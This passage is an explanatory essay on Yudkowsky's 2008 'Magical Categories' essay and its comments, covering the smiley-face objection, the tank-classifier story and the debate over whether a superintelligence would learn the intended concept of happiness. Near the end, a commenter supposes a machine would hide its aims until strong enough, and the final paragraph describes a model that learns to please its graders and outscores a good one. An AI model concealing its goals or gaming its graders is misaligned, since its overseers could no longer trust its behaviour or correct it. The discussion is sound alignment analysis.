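Even if everyone agreed on what was good, a programmer would still have to build that into a machine. In his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticized a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then to make that kind of happiness the goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligent machine would not make a mistake that any human could spot.

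Yudkowsky answered with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. It then classified another 100 photos, all correctly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new photos, it did no better than chance. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

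Mathematically, examples alone never determine which category you mean. There are 16 possible black-and-white images with four pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". If you label ten of the images, 64 ways of sorting the full set still fit all your labels. For any image you haven't labelled, 32 of these put it in "yes" and 32 put it in "no". Yudkowsky's own example has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images and far more ways to sort them. A machine can only learn from examples if it is already biased towards some patterns, and those may not be the ones you wanted.

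One commenter in the thread, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. He accepted that it could still fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal.

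Jadagul's reply to "Shane", which seems to belong to the same discussion, starts from this last point. A superintelligent machine could form a practically infinite number of categories, all of which pick out real patterns that might be useful. The right concept of happiness may well be among them. But the programmers are training the machine to care about one category, and they don't know whether it is the one they meant. Jadagul thought the danger was greatest with messy concepts like "good" and "happy".

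This answers Legg's objection, because a machine can fully understand what you wanted and still have a different goal. Testing might not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky noted that a machine whose only goal was to produce smiles would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could get them only by pleasing people. Another commenter thought it would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to make smiles in other ways.

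In a much later exchange under the essay, one commenter expected machines to get better at morality as they got smarter, just as they would at mathematics. Another replied that we understand arithmetic, so we know when to reward a machine for getting it right, but we have no test that would let us reward all good actions and only good actions.

Jadagul was not planning to work on friendly AI. Jadagul writes in the comment about attractors that someone who isn't trying to build it doesn't need to care whether people's values converge, and in a later comment reports not finding the project "terribly interesting".

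When Jadagul and Legg had this exchange, no program could use a word like "happy" the way people do. Large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, now can, and as of late 2026 the best of them easily tell a happy person from a microscopic smiley face. So Legg was right that capable machines would learn such concepts, and the vast number of possible categories was a poor predictor of which ones they would learn.

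Jadagul's worry about what a machine has been trained to care about is harder to resolve, because developers still have no reliable way to check. Suppose one model has learned to do good, and another has learned to do whatever its graders approve of. They will behave differently only when the graders make a mistake, and then the second model will get better marks.
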